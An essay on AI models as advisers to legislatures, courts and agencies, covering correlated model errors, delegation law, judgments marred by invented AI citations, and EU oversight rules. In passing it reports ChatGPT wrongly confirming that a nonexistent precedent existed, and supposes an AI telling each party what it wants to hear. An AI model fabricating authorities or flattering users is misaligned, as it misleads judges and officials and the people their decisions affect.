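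Human experts are scarce, take time to book and tend to know one field. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, argues that language models could serve legislators better in each of these ways. A legislator can question a model at any hour, ask it to explain a point again in plainer words, and have it connect economics with law. He notes that the shortage of experts is worst in developing countries. However, models may know less about those countries' laws. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. The best one answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. In written answers, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

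Like Lange, Špecián counts an AI's freedom from career and financial pressure as an advantage. But training builds the developer's choices about values into the model, such as when to withhold information that might do harm. He worries that legislators who rely on the model will absorb those choices without voting on them. The FDA could not remove those choices from a trained model the way it could keep a doctor with a conflict of interest out of a vote.

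An agency can measure some kinds of bias much better in an AI than in a person. Committees ask members to disclose their finances because nobody can observe how much a shareholding sways a member's vote. With an AI, the agency could write 1,000 fictional drug applications, submit each one twice under different manufacturers' names, and count how often the recommendation changed. A committee would not review 2,000 applications, and its members would recognize the second copy. The agency could run this test before appointing the AI and again after every update.

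Members of a human committee also influence one another. A junior member may keep quiet once the chair has spoken, but an official can question an AI in a new session without showing it anyone else's answer. She can then change one fact and ask again, or ask for the best case against its advice. The AI may still lean towards her view if she reveals it, as a clerk who needs a good reference from the judge might.

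Accountability is harder to reproduce. A professional reputation gives an adviser a reason to be careful and helps other people judge whether to trust them. An AI's track record can also help people judge it, but an AI has no reputation to protect in the way a neurologist does. Any pressure to be careful has to fall on the company that makes it, which might lose a contract. An AI also can't resign in protest, so the public may never learn that a minister ignored its advice.

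Replacing an AI adviser can also be more disruptive than replacing a person. A clerk's mistakes affect one judge's cases, and only that judge has to find a replacement. If every court in a state uses the same AI, a single flaw can affect all of them, and they would all have to replace it at once.

*Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making* (Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues, 2024) proposes human boards that are legally responsible for AI-assisted decisions, with some boards reviewing others. This would give people harmed by bad advice somebody to hold responsible. But it would not help a board notice errors in reasoning it can't follow, and a board liable for such errors might reject good advice too.

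AI advice should be easier to record than human advice, since a computer can store every question, document and answer, while a clerk's conversation with a judge usually leaves no record. But an official can also ask an AI the same question until she likes the answer, then put only that answer in the file. An agency could hardly do the same with a series of committees. If 30% of a model's answers support her preferred policy, five separate attempts give her an 83% chance of at least one favorable answer. The record therefore has to include every attempt, and someone other than the official has to keep it.

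An AI has no colleagues to offend, so the usual argument for keeping advice confidential, that people speak more frankly in private, doesn't apply to it. There may still be good reasons to protect the official's questions, which can reveal plans or personal data. A government that sends them to an outside supplier has to trust that supplier much as a judge trusts a clerk. But the government could often publish the answers. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends changes to the law, publishes provisional proposals and invites criticism before making final recommendations. A ministry that did the same with AI advice might hear from specialists about errors its own staff had missed.

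AI advice is also cheaper than human advice, at least until someone has to check it. An agency can afford to ask for advice on decisions too small to justify a committee, and to ask twenty times instead of once. But giving advice can also train the human advisers, a benefit that may not appear in a budget. Some law clerks later become judges, and clerking is part of how they learn to recognize a bad argument.

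### Why five advisers can be little better than one

Appointing several advisers helps because one can be right when another is wrong. Suppose a committee has five members, each is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 31%. The chance is about 36% for exactly four and 17% for all five, so the majority is right about 84% of the time.

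If five copies of one AI always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy. Most real groups fall between this and full independence. Suppose that in 60% of cases all five members give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. In the other 40% they answer independently, and their majority is right 84% of the time. Overall, the majority is right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 84% of cases, or about 75%. Mistakes that several advisers tend to make on the same questions are called *correlated errors*.

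| Five members, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right | All five agree | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 84% | 17% | 1.4% |
| They share one draw in 60% of cases | 75% | 67% | 27% |
| They always err together | 70% | 100% | 30% |

The last two columns matter more to a reviewer who can't check the content. If the members' errors are independent, unanimous agreement is rare and very reliable. With a shared draw in 60% of cases, unanimous agreement is common and wrong more than a quarter of the time, but the reviewer can't tell the two situations apart from five matching answers.

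### How often AI models make the same mistake

Much the same thing happened in the Colombian test. Manrique and colleagues report that when models answered one of its 305 multiple-choice questions incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 15 models averaged about 75% individually, so a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. The actual majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model. A few of the questions that nearly every model missed were unfair, for example because they concerned a document the models had not seen. But a missing document could mislead all of a court's advisers in the same way.

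In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families (a family is a line of models from one developer) whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, which divides the number of voters, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1) × the correlation, the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

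Panels of people did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions. That comparison probably favors people, because Kohli scored their answers against their own majority and simulated each panel by drawing answers at random, whereas members of a real committee may share a profession, a political outlook or a favorite textbook. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that typically put the figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3.

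Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In the Colombian test, models of similar ability gave similar answers, whichever company had made them. If this pattern continues, future advisers will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to all of them.

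Comparing models two at a time can also make a large group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

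The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to buy the second adviser from a different company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 models in five families, measuring how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of them. For two models that each accept 20%, this is 4% if their errors are independent and 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it much further, to 4.2%.

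The measurements followed the same pattern. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, which tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones. Still, a court choosing a second AI should probably consider how accurate it is before considering who made it.

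A less accurate person can be a better second adviser than another AI. In the earlier example, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a clerk who is right 80% of the time disagrees with it on 40 of those errors. A second AI that is as accurate as the first but shares 60% of its errors would disagree on only 20. But the clerk would also object wrongly in 190 cases, compared with 20 for the second AI, and someone would have to sort through those false alarms.

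A clerk's check on AI advice only works if the clerk's errors are independent of the AI's, which they won't be if the clerk has used the same AI. Similarly, an advisory committee could satisfy every rule on balance and disclosure while most of its members relied on one model to read the evidence. Agencies could ask members which AI systems they used, as they now ask about shareholdings.

### AI advisers to governments

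Some political leaders have consulted AI without creating a formal post. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and similar tools for a second opinion. Romania's prime minister went a little further in 2023 and introduced an AI called Ion as an honorary adviser that was supposed to gather citizens' opinions from social media.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made the most ambitious appointment of an AI adviser. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, a ministerial council, and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would start in January 2026, analyze decisions in real time and give technical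 advice. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as an advisory member of those boards.

In late summer 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the launch of the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialized AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal. They also compare each proposal with practice abroad and make recommendations from an approved set of sources. It is unclear whether this system replaces the one announced in 2025 or is part of it, or what the earlier system did between January and the summer.

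The government has announced an AI adviser and approved its launch, but little is known about how ministers use it. The official accounts leave out which models it runs on, how anyone tested it, how often ministers follow its advice and whether it has made a serious mistake. There seems to be no independent account of its work. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that a new decree-law lets AI make recommendations but not exercise official discretion. The law also requires agencies to tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision that affects them legally. Al Amir mentions no requirement for the Cabinet to publish the advice it receives.

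If the thirty-two advisers judged the same question and their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine models, they would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent advisers. They seem to divide up the work, so counting them as votes is somewhat unfair, but they could still share mistakes. If the financial and social advisers both rely on one growth forecast from the approved sources, an error in that forecast will affect both assessments, and ministers may take the second as confirming the first.

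### Does voting protect an assembly?

Špecián argues that democratic assemblies already have defenses against bad human advice, and that these should also work against bad AI advice. He imagines several hundred representatives who consult AI advisers, debate, and then vote. Each representative can question the AI privately and form a view before hearing the others, whereas today they mostly share the same reports and hearings. Debate then forces them to give reasons, which exposes invented facts and hidden value judgments. Voting deals with many of the remaining errors, because random errors that differ from member to member tend to cancel out.

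This account reasonably describes how assemblies cope with advisers who make *different* mistakes, but it fails when every member consults the same system. Suppose 101 members each have a 60% chance of being right on their own. They then gain access to an AI that is right 90% of the time, and each member follows its advice 30% of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

| Source of advice | Each member is right | The majority is right |
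|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| A separate adviser for each member, with independent errors | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| One AI that every member consults | 69% | Just over 90% |

The shared AI makes the assembly less accurate even though it makes every member more accurate. When the AI is wrong, only the 70% of members who ignore it can be right, and 60% of them are, which is 42% of the assembly. The majority therefore nearly always votes for the AI's wrong answer, even though most members didn't follow its advice.

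The 98% in the first row is too high for real assemblies, because members of a party usually vote together and many of them hear from the same lobbyists. If an assembly were right only 75% of the time on its own, a shared AI that was right 90% of the time might improve its decisions. A human report that everyone reads can also lead members to make the same mistake, but they know when they have all read it. If they have each talked privately with the same AI, they may think they reached the same view independently.

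Members who phrase their questions differently may get different answers, but the differences are not necessarily useful. If the AI tells each party what it wants to hear, its answers will mostly repeat what members already believed.

Debate can still catch some of the errors. Suppose an AI underestimates the flood risk in one valley because the official records are incomplete. The member who represents that valley remembers two floods and can say so. She can also object that the advice undervalues farmland. But if the AI is wrong about how rivers respond to heavier rainfall, perhaps nobody in the chamber will notice. A member who suspects a problem might ask the same AI whether she is right, and it could repeat the error.

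Špecián recognizes that AI's flaws may be harder to counter than those of human advisers, and he suggests extra safeguards. He proposes training a model specially for the assembly under publicly approved rules. This could reduce the developer's influence over the model's values, but it would also encourage every member to rely on one system. He also proposes consulting several different models, on the theory that unreliable information will make their answers diverge. But in the Colombian results, models that were wrong usually agreed with each other. Finally, he suggests publishing dissenting opinions and having models criticize one another, which could help if they don't all overlook the same flaw.

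Goldhaber sees a benefit in AI advisers reaching the same conclusions. If trustworthy advisers gave people everywhere similar answers about a danger, and everyone knew this, governments might find it much easier to act together. That could be valuable when the advice is right. But if the advisers shared a mistake, people would agree just as widely, and their agreement would make it harder for anyone who noticed the mistake to convince them.

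An assembly's research staff could analyze a major bill without using AI and publish their conclusions before members saw the AI's. The staff would probably make more mistakes than the AI, but they would be different mistakes. Members could then focus their debate on the points where the two analyses disagreed.

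## When relying on advice becomes handing over the decision

A member of an assembly may vote as an AI suggests without giving a reason. Judges and most officials have less freedom. If a statute gives a decision to a particular person or body, they must make it themselves unless the law allows *delegation*, which means passing the decision to someone else. Advisers may help, but the decision-maker must exercise her own judgment, and it is not obvious what that requires of a judge who has a memo she can't verify.

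### Deciding for oneself

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that subordinates could sift and analyze the evidence for him, but that he had to consider it himself before deciding.

An English case from 1970, *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, is closer to the problem of AI advice. The housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. A judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister was allowed to give the objection great weight but not to treat it as final.

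This conflicts with the arithmetic of deference, which implies that a reviewer who knows only that her AI adviser is right more often than she is should follow it in every case. If she adopted that as a policy, a court could well find it unlawful, as with the housing minister's policy, even though it would give people the most correct decisions.

She might argue that deciding whom to trust is itself an exercise of judgment. Courts accept this argument on questions of fact. A judge who can't calculate a toxic dose may rely on a toxicologist, provided she has considered whether the toxicologist is reliable and remains free to disagree. Courts are much less willing to accept the argument on questions of law, and those in England and the United States normally refuse to hear expert testimony on their own country's law because judges are supposed to know it. So the judge with the trust memo has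 the least room to defer on the principle that reconciles the precedents, which is also the part of the memo she is least able to check.

Human assistants have raised similar questions. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Dario Milo (2026) describes working in 1999 for Peter Reynolds, a South African lawyer who was arbitrating a commercial dispute. Reynolds explained his views, Milo wrote a first draft of the award, and Reynolds revised it. The losing party learned of this from Reynolds's bill and claimed that he had delegated the decision. In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal found no misconduct. The parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work, and the deciding question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

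Reynolds passed that test fairly easily. He told his assistant what he thought before there was a draft, and he knew more law than a trainee, so he could see where the draft went wrong. A judge who reads an AI's memo before forming a view, and who can't follow the decisive step in its reasoning, has neither advantage.

### Eleven errors in a South African judgment

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) contains the fullest judicial discussion of delegation to AI so far. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench, ruled that they should stay at the private school, and later ordered that this ruling take effect while the father appealed. He challenged the second order before three judges.

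Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's reasons (the table in the final judgment has 12). Some real cases had the wrong references, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments. The acting judge had also cited a case that didn't exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and everyone accepted that her counsel had not supplied the false references.

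Two of the three judges upheld the order and declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the *Lubbe* citation, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain. If she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father had been denied his constitutional right to have a court decide his case. Because this statement is conditional, it does not bind other courts.

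Opperman distinguished between AI as an assistant, which may summarize, research, edit and support drafting, and AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". A judge who uses AI for the final check on her own sources is treating it as such a verifier. An example from January 2025 shows the risk. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that another South African judge, E. Bezuidenhout, asked ChatGPT about a precedent that lawyers had cited but nobody could find. ChatGPT answered that the precedent existed and was relevant.

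Opperman also argued that "an essential quality of law is its verifiability", because other people must be able to find it and check it. An invented case fails that test. The cases in the trust memo can all be found in a library, but if its argument takes 400 steps that no lawyer can follow, people can't check what the AI concluded from them. Opperman's reasoning seems to count against adopting such an argument, though she was not considering one.

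Opperman decided the matter again using real authorities, reached the same result, and sent her judgment to the body that disciplines lawyers. Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had been much stricter. In a ruling that Opperman quotes, it declared that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents had no bearing on the result.

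Both approaches depend on someone noticing the invented case. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* points out that a litigant who suspects a machine decided her case has almost no way to prove it. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and South African courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. In *FJL v TGO* the parties' only evidence was the false citations, and even those did not lead to a finding. This evidence will disappear as AI advisers stop inventing cases, but judges could follow better advisers just as blindly, and would have more reason to. South Africa's judiciary is drafting a policy that, according to press reports cited by Webber Wentzel, would make judges disclose any material contribution from generative AI. Mawson reported in October 2026 that the policy was still unfinished.

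### An award set aside in Quebec

A Quebec judge was willing to infer from invented sources that an arbitrator had delegated his decision. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026), a care home had claimed about C$1.2 million for places it had kept available for 23 months without pay. Its contract gave it 90 days to file a formal notice of a dispute, but it filed one almost three years after the health authority's final refusal. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as late, citing one article and four decisions, none of which existed.

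Justice Martin Sheehan set aside a Quebec arbitration award, even though the arbitrator may well have been right, because he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Quebec courts may not set aside an award for legal error, and Sheehan rejected the argument that the outcome violated public policy, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted similar deadlines. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this ruling the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

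False sources do not necessarily show that an arbitrator delegated the decision. He could read the contract, decide for himself that the notice was late, and only then ask an AI for authorities to cite. That would be careless, but the decision would still be his. Sheehan needed only to find delegation more likely than not, and he gave heavy weight to the fact that *every* source the arbitrator relied on was false. He added that an award with minor AI use, or with errors on a less important point, might survive.

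He also said arbitrators should write their own reasons because, as Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed, people often discover that a first impression is wrong when they try to justify it. This argument applies even if an AI writes better reasons. A judge who decides for the daughter and then struggles to explain why may change her mind. If an AI writes the explanation, she may never notice the difficulty.

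Sheehan did not forbid help from clerks, researchers, translators or colleagues. He also distinguished cases about software that Canadian immigration officers use to display application files. Federal courts had upheld decisions made with it because the evidence showed that the officer, not the software, had decided.

### What Quebec's judges may ask an AI to do

On August 31, 2026, Quebec's chief justices signed common guidelines for the province's judges (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*). The guidelines are formally recommendations, but some of their wording is mandatory. Judges must not use generative AI to decide the outcome of a case, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons for a decision. In a press release, the chief justices declared that AI cannot do the work of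 judging "even in part" (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026).

A judge may still ask an AI to make a timeline of facts she has already identified, find information in a particular document, or summarize testimony without interpreting it. She must check everything against the source. An optional checklist covers whether she formed her own analysis first, kept a record of it, and could reject any suggestion without having to give a reason.

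These rules would exclude the trust memo and some of what Xavier Rodriguez does in Texas, such as asking AI for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. They mostly avoid the competence gap by limiting AI to tasks that a judge can check, given enough time. But they also prevent judges from using AI where it might help them most. For example, an AI adviser could not tell the 14 judges in the car-accident experiment that they had misunderstood the law on where Rodgers lived, because that would be legal reasoning.

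The guidelines depend on a distinction between descriptive selection, which means reporting who said what and in what order, and normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. An AI may do the first, but only the judge may do the second. The distinction is clear enough when an AI looks for every mention of a date, but much less clear when it writes a summary. An AI can't reduce 300 pages of testimony to three without some view of what matters.

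The chief justices say these rules suit a time when no court-approved tool is available, and they plan to revise them. The Superior Court of Québec (2026) has already tested nine specialized AI agents with 22 volunteer judges.

### When a score counts as the decision

In administration, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how far officials may rely on machines. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes, all with safeguards.

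In December 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder for an agency to use the word "solely" as a way out by having an official sign every decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every instance. Without this reading, the applicant would have been stuck, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA claimed it hadn't made a decision.

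Suppose a benefits office uses an AI adviser that recommends approving or refusing each claim, and an official signs the decision. If she nearly always follows the recommendation, the *SCHUFA* ruling suggests that the recommendation itself counts as the decision. The office would then need a law authorizing automated decisions, and claimants would need a way to contest them.

How often an official agrees with the AI doesn't show how much she relies on it. If she decided every claim independently and was right 97% of the time, and the AI was right 98% of the time, they would agree in about 95% of cases. If she signed every recommendation without opening a file, they would agree in 100%, which is not much higher. A better test would be to plant some wrong recommendations that plainly contradict the file and count how many she signs.

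Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. An agency can give an official that authority by changing her job description, but it can't easily give her the competence to correct an adviser that reasons better than anyone on its staff. On a strict reading, following AI advice that nobody at the agency is competent to correct is therefore automated decision-making, even if a conscientious person reads every page. The safeguards have the same weakness, because a claimant who asks for a human to reconsider her case will get one of the same people.

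### What the EU asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has its own rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI that agencies use to assess who qualifies for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

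- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to over-rely on machines
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it

Another article requires organizations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the kinds of system described here.

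Almost everything on this list concerns the overseer's understanding of the system, and none of it requires her to establish that a particular answer is right. A judge could satisfy Article 14 by knowing the AI's track record and known weaknesses well. This makes the article workable even when she can't follow the AI's reasoning, but also a fairly weak protection in such cases. She can override the memo but may have no good reason to, and experiments on automation bias give little reason to think that knowing about the bias will make her much better at spotting the AI's errors.

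For most systems, nobody has to measure whether the overseer catches errors. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, Article 14 normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. People can compare two photographs themselves, but a second judge would add little if neither judge could follow the trust memo.

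### How judges choose between experts

Long before AI, courts had to deal with reasoning that judges can't follow. In 1901 the lawyer Learned Hand, later a famous judge, wrote about this problem in an article on expert testimony. A court calls experts because jurors lack the knowledge to answer a question, but when two experts disagree, it asks those same jurors to decide which of them is right. Hand thought this made no sense and proposed that a neutral expert or panel advise the jury on the scientific principles instead.

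American courts have mostly chosen to screen experts before the jury hears them. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if it rests on reliable methods, and suggested several questions for assessing those methods. A judge could ask much the same questions about an AI adviser.

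| *Daubert* question | What a court could ask about its AI adviser | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Does the memo's principle predict recent rulings that the AI has not seen? | Another principle may predict them equally well |
| What is its error rate, and do standards control its use? | How often was it wrong on past cases of this kind? | Known answers come mostly from easier cases |
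| Have other experts reviewed it? | Have outsiders published tests of this version? | The company may have changed the model since |
| Do people in the field accept it? | Do trust lawyers and courts rely on it? | They may be relying on one another |

These questions are about the method, so a judge can use them to assess an expert without repeating the expert's work. But the judge has to understand them. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges for a study published in 2001, and only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be testable or what an error rate is. Later rulings also made judges look beyond the method. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. The judge has to follow at least some of the reasoning to see such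 a gap.

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in 1998 that screening doesn't solve Hand's puzzle. If a non-expert can't evaluate what two opposing scientists say, she has to choose between them by their credentials, reputation or manner. In a serious dispute both usually have excellent credentials, and manner is a poor guide to truth. Brewer concluded that her choice will often be arbitrary even when it happens to be right. He thought this unfair to the losing party, who is entitled to a decision reached by rational means, which he called "intellectual due process". He proposed that whoever decides the case should be trained in both law and the relevant science.

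This remedy works for toxicology, but it would not work for an AI adviser that reasons about trusts better than every trust lawyer, because no amount of training would qualify a person to judge its hardest arguments. However, Brewer's criticism is weaker for AI in one respect. A court can give two AI systems the same 300 past cases and score their answers, which it can't do with two toxicologists. Choosing the system that scores better is not arbitrary, as long as the new case resembles the old ones.

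Courts apply these safeguards to evidence that the parties offer. If the daughter's lawyer calls an expert, the son's lawyer can see the report, cross-examine the expert and call another. No one cross-examines the AI about a memo that the judge requested for herself, and no rule like *Daubert* requires her to ask about its error rate. Although it would take longer, a court could treat its AI adviser more like an expert witness by giving both sides the memo and time to reply, so that they could point out mistakes before the judge rules.

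### Reviewing procedure or substance

Judges also review agencies that know far more than they do. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the agency had not proved any danger to health. Many studies suggested harm, but no single study established it. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) by five votes to four. Two judges in the majority, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about how judges should review such a decision.

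Bazelon thought that judges with no technical training would do more harm than good by examining the scientific evidence themselves. He wanted them to concentrate on procedure, checking whether the agency had disclosed its evidence, heard critics, answered their objections and admitted what it didn't know. Other scientists could then find the errors that judges would miss.

Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to review the substance of agencies' decisions as well as their procedures. He thought judges should learn enough science to tell whether an agency had reasoned sensibly from its evidence, but leave the final choice between reasonable views to the agency. If judges looked only at procedure, an agency could hold every required hearing and still adopt an irrational rule.

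US law drew on both approaches. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach when it barred judges from imposing procedures that no statute required. In 1983 it held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how its decision follows from them, which is closer to Leventhal's approach. That year it also told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

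Leventhal's method would work well on much of the AI advice that public bodies receive now. A judge reviewing an AI-drafted aviation rule could learn enough to ask why it relies on one accident study and ignores another. The method gradually fails as the gap between the judge's competence and the AI's widens. If no amount of study would let her see whether the conclusion follows, she can only confirm that it looks reasonable, and a persuasive AI can make a bad argument look reasonable.

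Bazelon's method requires less of the judge. She could order the agency to keep a record of every question it asked the AI, publish the answers, have a rival AI criticize them, and respond to each serious objection. She can check all of this without knowing any toxicology. But Bazelon relied on outside scientists to catch what judges missed. If those scientists can't follow the AI's reasoning either, or if they use the same AI to write their comments, an error could remain even if the agency follows the procedure perfectly.

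Both judges also assumed that somebody at the agency understood the decision. The EPA's scientists could explain why they believed that lead in exhaust was getting into children's blood. If officials adopt an AI's conclusion that they can't explain, the reasons the agency gives are the AI's. A court that defers to the agency because of its expertise is then deferring to expertise the agency doesn't have. The court should at least ask whether the agency has tested the AI well enough to justify relying on it.

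### Dividing the work between judge and machine

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to mix the work of judges and machines. In their view, letting an AI assist a judge is not much safer than letting it decide, because the assistance can shape her view without her knowing it. They would have AI do well-defined tasks that don't need a judge's expertise, and have the judge do the rest unaided. Where the two kinds of task are hard to separate, lawmakers would have to choose openly whether a person or a machine should do both.

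In a recent South African case, the AI's task was easy to separate from the judge's decision. Mawson reports that in *Absa Bank v Masina*, a man facing repossession of his car said the bank had ignored some of his payments. The judge had ChatGPT match his payment records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment, and stated that she had checked the result. Both she and the losing party could check it with a calculator. ChatGPT only reconciled the records, and the judge decided what followed from the result.

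Openly dividing a task between a person and an AI also makes responsibility clearer. If an AI alone decided whether claims were filed in time, a court could measure its error rate, and everyone would know that a wrong date came from the AI. When a judge and an AI produce a draft together, the judge and an appeal court may both be unable to tell whose idea a paragraph was.

Tasks that stay separate from the decision are harder to find. Deciding which state's law governs a car accident looks like a technical step, and GPT-5 did it far more consistently than the judges did. But in that case the choice of law determined whether Parker's damages were capped, and it may have involved a judgment about fairness. A court that assigned this step to an AI as a technicality could be handing over the most important decision in the case. Preparing a timeline of the dispute can also influence the decision,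 because the timeline determines which events the judge thinks about first.

A strict division of the task also gives up a useful check. If a judge and an AI each answer the same question without seeing the other's answer, their disagreements show where to look for errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the two disagreed in 40 of the 50 cases the AI got wrong. For questions a judge can at least attempt, it would probably be better for both to do the whole task separately and then compare results. This also fits the judge's duty to decide for herself. It takes more of her time than dividing the task or reading a draft, so courts might have to reserve it for cases where a mistake would be serious.

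For questions that no judge can attempt, the proposal's main advantage is that lawmakers would have to say openly that they were giving the decision to a machine, and people could object. In private disputes, the parties can already make a similar choice. Milo describes an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for small construction disputes without witnesses. It summarizes each side's case, the parties check the summaries, and it drafts an award that a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalizes. The parties agree beforehand to this mix of human and machine work. Criminal defendants can't choose another forum, so consent would not solve the problem for them.

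### Presuming that the computer is right

In the Post Office Horizon cases in the United Kingdom, courts trusted a computer system that few people in the courtroom could examine. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, built by Fujitsu and its predecessor, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, and often prosecuted them. More than 900 people were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases based on Horizon's figures, and some went to prison.

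Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission had recommended dropping this rule, partly because it believed most computer errors were obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. After Parliament repealed it, courts presumed a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster who thought Horizon was wrong had to find that evidence in Post Office and Fujitsu records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon's faults before her trial. The court let the trial go ahead without the data, and in 2010 she went to prison while pregnant.

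In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued, a High Court judge examined Horizon in detail and found bugs that could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

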